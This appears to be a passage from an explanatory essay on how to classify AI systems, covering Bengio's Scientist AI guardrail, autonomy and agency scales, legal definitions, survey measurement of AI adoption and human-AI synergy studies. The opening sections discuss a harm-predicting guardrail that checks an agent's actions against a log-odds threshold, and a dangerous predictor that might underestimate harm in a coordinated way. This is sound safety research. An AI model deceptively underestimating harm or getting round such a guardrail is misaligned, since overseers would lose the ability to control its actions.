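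Gwern's essay contains an objection to any such plan, which is that predictions usually influence events too. When thousands of drivers follow the route that Google Maps recommends, the traffic changes, even though the software controls no cars. Bengio and colleagues anticipate this problem, giving the example of an election forecast that alters the result. They suggest asking the system what would happen if it didn't exist or had no influence. This should remove any benefit from making a forecast come true, but voters who read the forecast might still react to it. Their proposal therefore includes a guardrail that could withhold forecasts likely to have such effects.

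*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops the idea mathematically. Training would never reward a prediction for what happens after someone uses it. The training data would also keep claims separate from facts. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), a company's statement that its product is safe would count as evidence that the company made the statement, but would leave open whether the product is safe. Bengio and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, because such a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. The proof doesn't cover honest mistakes or misuse, and the procedure for labelling claims exists only as a list of requirements.

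It is uncertain whether competition would leave room for such a system. According to *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), most attempts at safety by design depart from the standard way of training leading models. A developer would need a reason to accept the disadvantages of doing so. The guardrail is the use most likely to survive, because it doesn't need a person to approve every action and so avoids much of the delay Gwern describes.

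The Scientist AI proposal supports dividing AI, but not into the usual four categories. A language model fine-tuned on human approval and a Scientist AI could both report a 2 per cent risk of harm, and both would count as predictive under the four-way scheme. Bengio and colleagues consider them very different because only the language model was rewarded in training for pleasing people.

### Questions about the whole class

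Some questions require a broad category, even when the systems work differently. A call for papers on agency in the journal *Organization Science* groups predictive, generative and agentic systems together. This is sensible, because finding out whether managers lose more decisions to agents than to risk scores requires studying both with the same measure. Lawmakers who write technology-neutral rules rely on similar reasoning.

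The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of evidence with advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations, also takes a broad view, but it covers only general-purpose AI, meaning models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. Its examples include language models, image and video generators, agents, robotics systems and programs that predict the structure of biological molecules. These examples cover all four kinds, but the definition excludes a sepsis score that does only one job.

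This grouping suits questions about development and control. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't recall them, whether people use the model to write letters or steer robots. For other questions, even this category is too broad. The review singles out agents as a heightened risk because they act autonomously, which gives people less chance to intervene before something goes wrong. Its 2026 edition also focuses on risks from the most advanced systems and drops bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the 2025 edition covered. Unfair scoring of job applicants is therefore largely outside its scope, even when a general-purpose model does the scoring.

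Using a single category doesn't avoid the problem of drawing lines, because its boundary is no clearer than those of the four kinds. Kerry and Mishra use AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as their example of narrow AI. But the safety review counts AlphaFold 3 as general-purpose because scientists can adapt such models to related tasks, such as designing small proteins.

### Kinds of use rather than kinds of model

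Defenders of the four-way split can accept most of this. Their best reply is that the kinds describe deployments, meaning particular uses of a system with particular permissions, rather than models. The safety review makes a related distinction between GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software. One model can then belong to different kinds in different uses, just as the same type of van can be an ambulance or a bakery's delivery vehicle and need different rules in each role.

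The reply fits the definitions, which already refer to what a system puts out and who acts on it. The drawback is that a system can change from one kind to another while its product name and model stay the same. For example, a hospital can turn a drafting program into an agent by switching off the step at which a doctor approves its orders.

Hybrid systems are a harder test. Suppose the hospital's agent checks the sepsis score of every patient it handles and orders antibiotics whenever the score exceeds 80. The system as a whole is agentic, but it contains a predictive component. Earlier findings about the score's accuracy should mostly carry over, because a score that misses one case in five will miss those cases whether a nurse or an agent receives it. Findings about how nurses respond to alarms won't carry over, since no nurse sees the score. The agent can also make its own mistakes, such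 as looking up the wrong patient. A researcher should therefore record the type of the whole deployment and of each important component, and decide which of them a given finding is about.

The order can also be reversed, so that the agent proposes and the predictor checks. In *AI Safety*, an agent proposes to install a software patch and a predictor first estimates the likely benefits and harms. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues give a rule for such checks, which compares the odds of harm if the system acts with the odds if it holds back. With p for the probability of harm, the rule blocks the action when:

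log(p_act ÷ (1 − p_act)) − log(p_hold ÷ (1 − p_hold)) > α

The operator chooses the threshold α. If the patch carries a 2 per cent risk of harm and leaving the software alone carries 1 per cent, the difference is about 0.70 (using natural logarithms). A threshold of 0.5 would block the patch and a threshold of 1 would allow it. This check replaces approval by a person. The deployment is agentic, but its safety depends mostly on a prediction and a threshold, which the label "agentic" doesn't describe.

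It may also matter whether the agent and the predictor run on the same model. A model that misjudged a patch when proposing it could repeat the error when checking it, and models that favour résumés they wrote might also favour their own plans. This possible link between agent and predictor is the part of the case for breadth that the reply can't answer, so studies of deployments should name the model.

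### Kinds with fuzzy edges

Hybrids would rule out a division into kinds if every kind needed a strict definition. Gold has one, since every gold atom has 79 protons and no other atom does. Few categories outside physics and chemistry can be defined so strictly, and philosophers of science, notably Richard Boyd, have described a looser sort of kind. Its members share a cluster of properties that some mechanism keeps together, but no single property is required for membership. For example, a mallard may be unusually pale or missing a leg, and mallards sometimes breed with pintails, producing ducks that are hard to classify. Biologists can still learn about mallards in general from a sample, because common descent and interbreeding keep most of their features together.

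On this view, the hospital's antibiotic-ordering agent is no more a problem for classification than a hybrid duck is. But a category with fuzzy edges is a kind only if its properties occur together more often than chance would produce, and for a reason.

Embodied systems meet this test best. They move things, they have to respond within fractions of a second, and some of their mistakes injure people. These properties go together for physical reasons, since a person cannot approve 50 commands a second or reverse a collision. The link is weakest in borderline cases of robotics, such as a slow arm sorting test tubes behind a screen, which moves things but poses little danger.

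Agentic systems also have a plausible mechanism linking their traits, because the scaffolding feeds each result, including any errors, into the next step. But these traits don't always occur together. When a doctor has to approve every order, the product still has an agent's tools and planning, but the doctor can stop an error before it spreads.

The traits that cluster in generative systems come more from what the systems produce than from the technique they use. Errors in clinical notes are hard to count because there is no single right way to write a note, and that would be true however the software worked. The lack of a single right answer matters less for computer code, which a programmer can run and test.

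The case for studying predictive systems separately is the weakest of the four. Their properties used to go together because developers trained each model on past cases of one outcome. The model could only score new cases for that outcome, and a person had to decide what to do. With a general-purpose model, an employer can change what the score measures by rewriting a sentence of the instructions, ask for reasons in the same reply, and let the same model send the rejection. Predictive systems then have only the score in common, which may be too little to support general findings.

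The idea of property clusters supports some of the four categories better than others, and only on the basis of reasoning about how the systems work. To test it, researchers could choose a few hundred deployments and record who acts on the output, how many steps run without approval, whether anyone can undo the result and how easily people can tell that it was wrong. If the deployments fell into four groups with few cases in between, the scheme would be justified. If they were scattered, it would be better to record the properties themselves, such as the degree of autonomy, than to sort systems into kinds.

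## The case for sorting by properties or by use, or for dropping the word

A hospital can describe its delivery robot without deciding what kind of AI it is. It can record how much the robot does without approval and how much it can change, and compare it with other systems on those scales. It could instead record only what the robot is for, or stop calling it AI. Each approach has supporters, and none requires treating AI as a single category or dividing it into four kinds.

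### Four scales

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, describe a system by its autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Autonomy is how far it can act without outside direction, and efficacy is its power to affect its surroundings. Goal complexity is how complicated the goals are that it can pursue, and generality is how wide a range of tasks it can do. Each property has six levels. Three of the scales are simple ladders:

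| Level | Autonomy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only as the person in charge dictates | Has no goal | Can't do any task |
| 1 | Does one task automatically, with everything else under direct oversight | Pursues one goal fairly directly | Masters one task but can't transfer the skill, even to similar tasks |
| 2 | Does a range of tasks, but a person must stay engaged and ready to take over | Pursues one goal through a more complex sequence of actions | Masters a set of closely related tasks, such as board games |
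| 3 | Does most tasks independently, but needs a person's input for critical decisions | Breaks a complex goal into subgoals and pursues them fairly directly | Works across different areas, such as language, logic and creative work |
| 4 | Does every task independently in certain circumstances, with a person overseeing the rest | Balances and sequences many subgoals, some of them hard in themselves | Works in most areas of human thought |
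| 5 | Does every task without oversight or control | Also generates its own goals without limit and interprets vague instructions | Can do every cognitive task that people can |

Efficacy depends on where a system acts and how much it can change there. A simulated environment is self-contained and often resettable, like a computer game. In a mediated environment, the system affects the real world only through people who interpret its output or act on it. In a physical environment it acts on objects directly, and the results may be irreversible. A system that only observes changes nothing. A constrained system has small, local and temporary effects, an intermediate one makes substantial and lasting changes, and a comprehensive one can reshape its environment almost completely. Together these give the level of efficacy:

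| | Simulated | Mediated | Physical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Constrained | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Intermediate | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Comprehensive | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Moving from a mediated to a physical environment therefore counts as much as moving from constrained to intermediate impact, an equivalence based on a judgement about risk rather than a measurement.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel scored several systems on scales that include autonomy and goal complexity. On these scales, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model with software tools, is closer to Waymo's self-driving car than to AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go. AlphaGo and the language model both pursue a goal over many steps, so both are agents in a broad sense. They have the same autonomy score (3) but differ by two levels on each of the other scales. The language model and the car have the same goal complexity score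 (4) and differ by one level on each of the others.

### The hospital's systems on the same scales

The imaginary hospital gives a similar result. Suppose that a doctor has to approve the orders placed by the agent that follows up abnormal kidney tests. Suppose too that the hospital has a simpler agent for filling cancelled appointments. It finds the empty slot, messages the next patient on the waiting list and books whoever accepts, without asking staff. Reasonable scores would be:

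| System | Kind | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis score | Predictive | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Note-drafting program | Generative | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Follow-up agent | Agentic | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Rebooking agent | Agentic | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Delivery robot | Embodied | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The two agents differ by one level on each of the four scales, a total of 4. The rebooking agent and the robot differ by a total of only 1, as do the sepsis score and the note-drafting program. The follow-up agent is also closer to the robot (3) than to the rebooking agent. If researchers found that staff stop paying attention to systems that rarely need them, that finding would probably apply to the rebooking agent and the robot, but it might well not apply to the follow-up agent, which needs a doctor several times a day.

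Adding up the differences is crude, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't do it. The levels are ranks, so the step from 1 to 2 may be much smaller than the step from 3 to 4. The totals also treat the scales as equally important. Only one level of efficacy separates the rebooking agent from the robot, but the agent is unlikely to do anything worse than waste an appointment, while the robot could knock down a patient on crutches. In a study of injuries, readers would learn more from the word "embodied" than from the whole profile. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call their efficacy table a rough guide and suggest that speed, scale and reversibility could improve it.

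Profiles track change better than kinds do. If the hospital stops requiring a doctor's approval, the follow-up agent moves from 3 to 4 on autonomy, although its name, model and kind stay the same. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that new tools or a better memory can also change a profile, and see a case for regularly reassessing each deployment.

### Autonomy as a choice

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, concentrate on autonomy, which they define as how far an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. They name each of their five levels after the user's role. For the follow-up agent, with a doctor as the user, the levels would work like this:

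- **Level 1, operator.** The doctor plans the work and makes the decisions. The agent helps on request, perhaps by summarising earlier kidney results. It may suggest a step but doesn't take it without approval.
- **Level 2, collaborator.** The doctor and the agent plan together and divide up the tasks. The doctor can edit the agent's work or take it over at any time.
- **Level 3, consultant.** The agent leads, and asks for the doctor's expertise and preferences, such as how soon to see the patient. The doctor can request changes but may not be able to take over.
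- **Level 4, approver.** The agent contacts the doctor only when it meets an obstacle it can't resolve, needs a password, or wants to do something consequential that requires approval.
- **Level 5, observer.** The agent makes every decision. The doctor can read a log of what it does and switch it off, but can't otherwise intervene.

The same model with the same tools could run at any of these levels. Feng and colleagues therefore separate autonomy from capability (how well an agent performs) and from agency (the capacity to form an intention and carry it out). An agent with dozens of tools that keeps asking its user for advice has more agency but less autonomy than one that has only a calculator and runs unsupervised in the background all day. Two hospitals that bought the same product could run it at levels 2 and 4, and a researcher who recorded only the product's name would miss the difference.

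To find an agent's level, Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation". A tester first runs the agent alone on a set of tasks. If its success rate reaches a chosen pass mark, it is at level 5. If not, the tester repeats the tasks while giving approvals, as a level 4 user would, and then adds more help each time until the agent passes. Suppose the follow-up agent completes 80 per cent of its tasks alone and 92 per cent with approvals. It is at level 5 if the pass mark is 75 per cent, but at level 4 if the pass mark is 90 per cent. A weak agent that never asks for help could also get a low level because it often fails. The test therefore measures capability as well as design, which Feng and colleagues wanted to keep separate.

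They also suggest that an outside body could issue certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may run, given its model, tools and setting. The developer would have to renew the certificate when any of these changed. Researchers could then copy the level from the certificate instead of working it out themselves.

### Inner workings and learning methods

Wissuchek and Zschech (2025), in *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems*, describe AI systems on eight scales: what a system knows, what it can perceive, how it reasons, how it acts, when it runs, how it uses context, whether it learns after release, and how it handles rules and values. Each scale runs from 0 (not agentic) to 3 (a speculative human-like level). On the reasoning scale, for example, a system at level 0 answers in one go, at level 1 it breaks a task into steps, at level 2 it also checks and revises its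 work, and at level 3 it takes account of what others believe and want.

These scales describe a system's inner workings in more detail than Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's do, but they are less informative about the harm the system could cause, since none of them separates acting on physical objects from acting through software. They would suit a study of whether patients confide more in a system that remembers them, but would be a poor choice for a study of accidents.

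*Not All AI Systems Are Created Equal* (Glaser and Jarrahi, 2025) sorts systems mainly by how they learn. Rule-based systems follow instructions written by people. Supervised systems learn from examples labelled with the right answer, such as past patients with and without sepsis. Unsupervised systems look for patterns in data without such labels, and reinforcement learning systems learn from rewards. The paper also includes hybrid and generative systems. Glaser and Jarrahi argue that these systems play different roles in organisations and need different human expertise, and that researchers miss these differences when they treat AI as a generic concept.

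The learning method is a good clue to the source of some faults. If doctors used to miss sepsis in young patients, a system that learned from their records could miss it too. But the method doesn't show who acts on the result, and many systems use more than one method. AlphaGo learned from professional players' games and then by playing against itself, and developers often refine a language model with rewards after pre-training. The more often developers combine methods, the more systems will fall into the hybrid category, and the less researchers will learn from that category.

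### Scales that don't agree

The main weakness of scales is that researchers have to agree on how to use them. The sepsis score could get a 0 for efficacy, because it only reads data and produces a number. It gets a 2 in the table above because nurses act on it, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel gave an early version of ChatGPT a 2 because people act on its output. If another researcher gave the sepsis score a 0, the difference between it and the note-drafting program would rise from 1 to 3.

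Wissuchek and Zschech show how much can depend on one such choice. They scored four products as they stood in February 2025, using estimates where companies had published too little information. They divided their eight scales into four for how a product thinks and four for how it deals with its surroundings, and counted a total of 6 or more in either group as high. OpenAI's Operator, which could fill in web forms, scored 8 and 6, making it a "complex agent". Microsoft's Copilot Agents, which automate repeatable office tasks, scored 5 and 6, making them "task agents". If either product had scored one point lower on a scale in the second group, such as how it acts, it would have changed type.

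Different scales can also use the same word for different things. For Feng and colleagues, "consultant" is level 3 and describes the user. In a 2023 scale by Morris and colleagues, included in the survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026), "consultant" is level 2 and describes the AI. "Collaborator" is level 2 for Feng and colleagues but level 3 for Morris and colleagues. A reader who saw only "the system works as a consultant" couldn't tell whether the person or the software was in charge.

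New autonomy scales keep appearing. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) introduces one with levels from 0 to 4, although the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* reuses Feng and colleagues' levels. Dignum and Dignum (2025), in *Agentifying Agentic AI*, report that there are no agreed methods or benchmarks for assessing the autonomy of agentic systems.

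Kasirzadeh and Gabriel accept that their properties need better measures and suggest some. Researchers could estimate goal complexity from the length of the tasks a system completes, compared with how long people usually take to do the same tasks. For efficacy, they mention "empowerment", a number between 0 and 1 for how far a system's actions can influence what it senses next. A score below 0.33 would mean the system's impact is constrained, and a score of 0.67 or more would mean it is comprehensive. Using empowerment could make scoring more consistent, but it wouldn't show how much the consequences matter, since a program could have a great deal of control over a game and harm nobody.

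Until researchers agree on measures, they can keep their work informative by reporting the facts behind each level. For example, a paper that rates a system "Autonomy 3" can also state that a doctor approves every order. Readers will still understand that fact if the scale goes out of fashion, or if they use a different scale and the rating means little to them.

### Naming the use instead

Lawmakers have a particular reason to avoid a vague category, because people need to know whether a rule applies to them. In *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, Schuett (2019) argues that rules shouldn't use the term "AI" to state what they cover. Schuett argues that a legal definition should include the cases that need regulation, exclude those that don't, and be precise, understandable, easy to apply and flexible enough to accommodate technical change.

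Definitions of AI meet only the last of these clearly. A definition based on achieving goals, for example, would include a harmless game-playing program but might exclude a self-driving car that can't reliably recognise pedestrians, because the car fails to achieve its goal. Defenders of a broad definition reply that many laws use imprecise terms and that courts cope with them. Schuett answers that "AI" is unusually vague, and that leaving the courts to define it only changes who has to solve the problem.

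Schuett argues that lawmakers should start with the risk they want to reduce and identify its main causes. A cause may be a technical approach (such as reinforcement learning), a use (such as facial recognition) or a capability (such as moving objects or making decisions without a person). For example, an assistant that can buy things may call for consumer protection, while one that only reminds people of friends' birthdays doesn't.

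None of these definitions is enough alone. In Schuett's openly subjective assessment, definitions by use meet four of the six requirements but leave out some risky cases. Definitions by capability also meet four, but they include too much, since a vending machine moves objects just as an industrial robot does. Schuett therefore recommends combining them, for example in a rule for facial recognition systems that police use and that were trained by supervised learning.

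Researchers could define their subjects in the same way. A study of rejected job applicants might cover any software that screens applications, whether it is a simple formula or an agent that runs the whole process. This makes sense if applicants mainly mind that no person read their application. The four-way scheme would divide these systems among separate studies, while a study of "AI" might also include the program that writes the job advertisements.

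But sorting by use can hide a fault that several uses share. Suppose the hospital's note-drafting program, its follow-up agent and a program that writes to patients all run on the same general-purpose model. After an update, the model sometimes drops the word "no" when it summarises, so "no allergy to penicillin" becomes "allergy to penicillin" in clinical notes, referrals and letters. If staff file problems by use, three departments will each see a small fault in a different system and may try to fix it separately. Staff who had recorded which model each system runs on would see that the three faults have the same cause.

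Kasirzadeh and Gabriel warn that general-purpose agents may spread risks from one area to another in this way. Schuett similarly accepts that specific uses would be less helpful for future systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of tasks, and that lawmakers might do better to name dangerous capabilities, such as repeatedly improving their own performance. For today's systems, researchers can easily address the problem by recording the model and its version as well as the use. Use would then no longer be the only basis for sorting, but Schuett never proposed that it should be.

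### Doing without "AI"

Bender rejects the term "AI" altogether, arguing that it has never referred to a coherent set of technologies and that it helps companies sell things. People tend to imagine a mind behind fluent text, so a chatbot can seem to understand what it produces. If a program that scores criminal suspects is also called "AI", it benefits from that impression, even if nobody has shown that it works. Bender adds that discussions of AI without a working definition risk incoherence, and prefers to name the specific technology.

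There is some historical support for dropping the word. During the "AI winters", when funders lost interest in AI, researchers kept working on image processing, speech, planning and other practical problems, often without using the term. Those fields had their own conferences and journals and evidently didn't need a common name. It is less clear that researchers could have studied a question spanning all of them, such as how automation affects responsibility for mistakes, without some broader term.

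Some organisations have tried to stop using the term "AI". In March 2022 the Center on Privacy & Technology at Georgetown Law announced, in an essay by its director, that it would stop using "artificial intelligence", "AI" and "machine learning" in its work on the harms of digital technology (Tucker, 2022, *Artifice and Intelligence*). The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group unrelated to the health records company Epic, prefers "automated systems" as the general term. That term doesn't suggest intelligence, but it still groups different kinds of system together. A survey that asked nurses how often they use automated systems would be at least as hard to interpret as one that asked about AI.

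Mueller (2024), in *Rethinking AI Governance*, rejects the label for a different reason. Mueller argues that what people call AI is one outgrowth of a digital ecosystem of computing devices, networks, data and software. The problems that people blame on AI appeared earlier in the history of computing and the internet, so "AI governance" is really digital governance. If the hospital's note-drafting program leaked patients' conversations, for example, the causes might be careless storage and a badly written contract, and an ordinary billing program could have leaked the same records.

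Researchers may attribute to AI an effect that comes from what it is used for. Suppose that employees report more stress after their employer introduces AI to monitor their work. The cause might be the monitoring, and a simple program that counts keystrokes might have had the same effect. A study could test this by comparing employees monitored by AI with employees monitored by the simpler program. If it compared them only with unmonitored employees, it could not separate the effect of AI from the effect of monitoring.

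However, Mueller goes too far in concluding that governing AI requires control of the whole ecosystem. A hospital can require doctors to sign machine-drafted notes without controlling the supply of computer chips. Mueller's *It's just distributed computing* itself recommends rules for specific applications of machine learning, which is close to Schuett's position and requires no such control. Some of AI's problems also differ importantly from those of older computing. A faulty database may lose the record of a patient's allergy, but it is unlikely to invent an allergy in a convincing sentence, as a language model might.

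The greatest difficulty with dropping the word is that other people will go on using it. The US National Defense Authorization Act for the 2019 fiscal year contains a five-part definition of artificial intelligence. New York City's *Typology of AI* keeps "AI" as an umbrella term and sorts the city's tools beneath it. Funding is also labelled "AI", and Bender cites an estimate that global investment in AI reached $252.3 billion in 2024. A researcher who avoided the term could still study the systems this money paid for, but would have trouble tracing the spending.

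Critics of the word "AI" can't choose its replacement either. Sinha (2026) reports in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* that President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly in September 2026 that "super intelligence" would be a better name. That would make the problem Bender describes worse. Sinha also criticises the language around AI, but compares the concept to privacy. Lawyers still use the word "privacy", although the legal scholar Daniel Solove treats it as a cluster of related protections with no single definition.

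For most researchers a compromise would be enough. They can put "AI" in the abstract, so that reviewers and officials find the study, and name the specific technology in the questions they ask and the conclusions they draw. Jarrahi and Sawyer, in *Technological Non-Specificity and the Toaster Test*, offer a rule of thumb for judging how much attention a study of work pays to the technology itself. What counts as enough detail depends on the view a researcher takes, as the follow-up agent shows:

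| View | What to report | For the follow-up agent |
|---|---|---|
| One category | That the system is AI, and which general-purpose model it runs on, if any | AI, with the name and version of its language model |
| Four kinds | The kind of the whole deployment and of each important part | Agentic, with a generative model inside |
| Properties | The level on each scale and the facts behind it | Autonomy 3, efficacy 3, goal complexity 3, generality 2; a doctor approves its orders |
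| Learning method | How the system learned, and from what | Learned to predict text, then refined with rewards |
| Use | The task, the people affected and any risky capability | Arranges tests and appointments for patients with abnormal kidney results; can place orders once a doctor approves |
| No "AI": Bender | The specific technology, by name | A language model connected to the hospital's records and booking software |
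| No "AI": Mueller | The devices, networks, data and software involved | Which records it reads, where the hospital stores them, and which companies supply the software and the network |

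## Does pooling all AI together distort research findings?

Reporting these details for every study is only worth the effort if omitting them misleads readers. There is good evidence that results can change a great deal depending on what researchers count as AI or as using it, but much less that results depend on the kind of system, mainly because hardly anyone has tested this.

### Papers that don't define AI

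Collins, Dennehy and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence in information systems research*, reviewed 98 papers from 2005 to 2020 in the field that studies how organisations use computing. Fifty-four gave no clear definition of the AI involved, and 7 of the other 44 cited no source for theirs. Collins and colleagues counted as many as 28 definitions. Some covered any machine that performs functions people associate with the human mind, several covered only machine learning or deep learning, and one described service robots.

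The problem is smaller than these figures suggest. Most of the 54 papers used AI as a research method, and someone who uses machine learning to sort customer reviews by topic isn't making a claim about AI. A paper can also describe its system precisely without defining AI, while quoting a textbook definition doesn't identify the system studied. Rystrøm and colleagues' more recent finding, that 55 per cent of papers on AI in government gave too little information to classify the system, is therefore more worrying.

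The sample shows how a general term can hide a narrow body of evidence. Well over half of the 98 papers were mainly about machine learning and only 3 were mainly about robotics, so conclusions about "AI" drawn from this literature would rest on very little evidence about robots.

Research on AI in general also differs in tone from research on specific applications. In *Artificial intelligence at work*, Bankins, Weaver and colleagues (2026) reviewed how the branches of organisational science study AI and found two clusters of papers. Those on specific applications tended to spell out what the AI could do, or to look at one industry or business function. Those on AI in general did this less often, were less empirical, and were more likely to present AI as radically disruptive or to focus on harm to workers.

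This is a correlation with several possible explanations. Writing about AI in general may encourage sweeping claims, but researchers who expect a revolution may also prefer the general subject. The papers in the two clusters also address different questions. A study of one hospital's note-drafting program can't observe unemployment across the economy, so the lack of such findings doesn't show that fears about it are exaggerated. Part of the contrast may come from the method, because Bankins and colleagues formed the clusters from indicators of how papers conceptualise and investigate AI. *STUDY SAMPLE* (Marrone and Bankins, 2025) archives the sample, so another team could sort the same papers by kind of system and see whether the tone still differs.

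### A survey question that nearly doubled AI use

Official statistics give a clearer example of a definition changing a result. The US Census Bureau regularly surveys businesses from a sample of 1.2 million. From September 2023 it asked whether a business had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". In November 2025 it changed this phrase to "in any of its business functions". According to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026), the measured share of firms using AI then rose from about 10 per cent to 17 per cent.

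Real growth can explain little of this. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that use had risen by only 3.9 percentage points in the year to September. The new question counted firms that used AI for marketing, administration or finance, which the old one had left out.

The rewording also changed comparisons between industries. Allen reports that the measured rate of AI use rose by 7.5 points (159 per cent) in manufacturing and by 10.6 points (47 per cent) in professional services such as law and accounting. These figures imply a rise from about 5 to 12 per cent of manufacturers, and from about 23 to 33 per cent of professional firms. Professional firms were almost five times as likely as manufacturers to report using AI under the old question, but less than three times as likely under the new one.

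But the Bureau widened only the business functions in the question, not the kinds of AI, so the jump from 10 to 17 per cent isn't evidence about the effect of pooling different systems. Any such evidence has to come from a gap that remained after the change.

The St. Louis Fed economists used a European survey covering 32 countries to estimate how many American firms used AI for any purpose. In Europe, about five times as many firms use AI for some purpose as use it in production. About 7 per cent of American firms used AI in production in early 2025, so the European ratio implied that 34 per cent used it for some purpose. The share measured with the reworded question was half that. The gap is larger if the projection starts from October's figure of 10 per cent, which implies 45.4 per cent.

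The two surveys also describe AI differently. The American one asks a single general question with a few examples, while the European one lists eight technologies, including speech recognition and image recognition, and asks about each. A restaurant owner whose telephone system transcribes bookings might answer "no" to a question about AI but tick "speech recognition" on a list. The economists think this may explain part of the gap, and special editions of the American survey that asked about more technologies or more business functions found higher rates. The European survey excludes firms with fewer than ten employees, but excluding them from the American figures makes little difference. The European pattern may also not hold in the United States.

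Allen also describes a survey of business executives that allows a cleaner comparison. In November 2025, an estimated 78 per cent of the American workforce worked for firms that used AI, and 54 per cent for firms that used large language models. Both estimates came from the same survey and month and used the same weighting, so the 24-point difference should mostly reflect the technology. If every firm that used language models also counted as using AI, nearly a third of the workers at "AI-using" firms were at firms without language models. Using the 78 per cent figure to measure access to chatbots at work would therefore badly overstate it. The executives had answered these questions only once, so nobody knows how stable the gap is.

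Other measurement choices matter at least as much as whether to pool all AI together. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18 per cent of firms used AI in a business function, but these firms employed 32 per cent of workers, because large firms use AI more. It also found that workers used AI for their tasks in 23 per cent of firms, including some that hadn't formally adopted it. A newspaper could accurately report any of these figures as the extent of AI use in American business. Separate figures for each kind of AI would help answer some questions, but researchers would still have to choose whether to count firms or workers.

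### Do people and AI work better together?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did a task alone, how well the AI did it alone, and how well the two did it together. Many experiments had several conditions or measures, which gave 370 effects.

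Vaccaro and colleagues calculated two results, which they call augmentation and synergy:

augmentation = (people with AI − people alone) ÷ standard deviation

synergy = (people with AI − the better of people alone and AI alone) ÷ standard deviation

An experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, included in the review, shows why the two results can have opposite signs. Participants trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent of the time with the AI's advice. The AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time, so people with AI advice were more accurate than people alone but less accurate than the AI alone.

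This was also the average pattern. The table shows it, along with the main moderators that the review tested:

| Experiments | Effects | Synergy | Augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | −0.23 | +0.64 |
| Decision tasks | 336 | −0.27 | +0.65 |
| Creation tasks | 34 | +0.19 | +0.52 |
| AI better alone | 249 | −0.54 | +0.74 |
| People better alone | 121 | +0.46 | +0.40 |

In a decision task, people choose between options or give a number. In a creation task, they produce something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The gain for creation tasks could be due to chance, since its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −0.09 to +0.48. However, the difference between the two types of task is statistically significant.

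The overall figure for synergy is close to the figure for decision tasks because over 90 per cent of the effects came from those tasks. If decision and creative tasks had counted equally, the average would have been (−0.27 + 0.19) ÷ 2 = −0.04, or almost no loss. These real data have the same weakness as the invented studies of employees' sense of control. Someone who read only the average of −0.23 might advise a design studio to choose between its designers and its AI, although the few studies of creative work suggest, if anything, that it should keep both.

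The same pooling did little to distort the finding on augmentation, because AI helped people by similar amounts in both types of task. The average is therefore a reliable guide to whether AI improves people's work in either type, but it may overstate the improvement, because there were signs that studies with large gains were more likely to be published. Pooling can thus distort one finding but not another, even when both come from the same experiments.

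The averages also leave most of the variation unexplained. The supplement to *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, the preprint of this review, gives the variance of the true effects for synergy as 1.19. A prediction interval based on that variance runs from about −2.4 to +1.9, ignoring uncertainty in the average. A manager can therefore learn very little from the average about whether a particular combination of people and AI will work.

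### Why the task is only a rough guide to the kind

The difference between decision and creation tasks doesn't confirm the four-way split, because these tasks correspond only loosely to predictive and generative AI. Task type describes what the person and the AI have to produce together, not the kind of system. A doctor who asks a language model for the most likely diagnosis, for example, is using a generative system for a decision task. No task type corresponds to agents or robots.

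Creation tasks don't all show gains either. In one experiment in the review, an AI system drafted summaries of online posts and people edited them. The edited summaries scored 5.5 out of 7, better than the AI's own (4.7) but worse than those people wrote without help (5.8). Some decision tasks do show clear gains. Hemmer and colleagues trained a system to classify the images it was surer about than a person would be and pass the rest to people. Together, the system and the people classified 84 per cent of the images correctly, compared with 75 per cent for the AI alone and 67 per cent for the people alone.

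According to the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, groups that included both people and AI systems outperformed medical professionals alone and AI systems alone. The study analysed over 40,000 diagnoses of more than 2,100 realistic cases. People and machines made different errors, which tended to cancel out when researchers combined their answers. Errors have less chance to cancel out in the usual experiment, where one person sees the AI's advice and then decides.

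The strongest moderator in the 2024 review, ahead of both the task and the technology, was whether people or the AI did better alone. Synergy was −0.54 when the AI did better and +0.46 when people did. Cabrera and colleagues ran their experiment on photographs of birds as well as hotel reviews, with the same interface, participant pool and AI accuracy. On the birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI alone 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. Both systems were predictive and both tasks were decisions, yet the combination scored 9 points above the better of the two on the birds and 4 points below it on the hotel reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to ignore the AI. If they are right, whether combining people with AI helps or hurts can depend more on the user than on the kind of AI.

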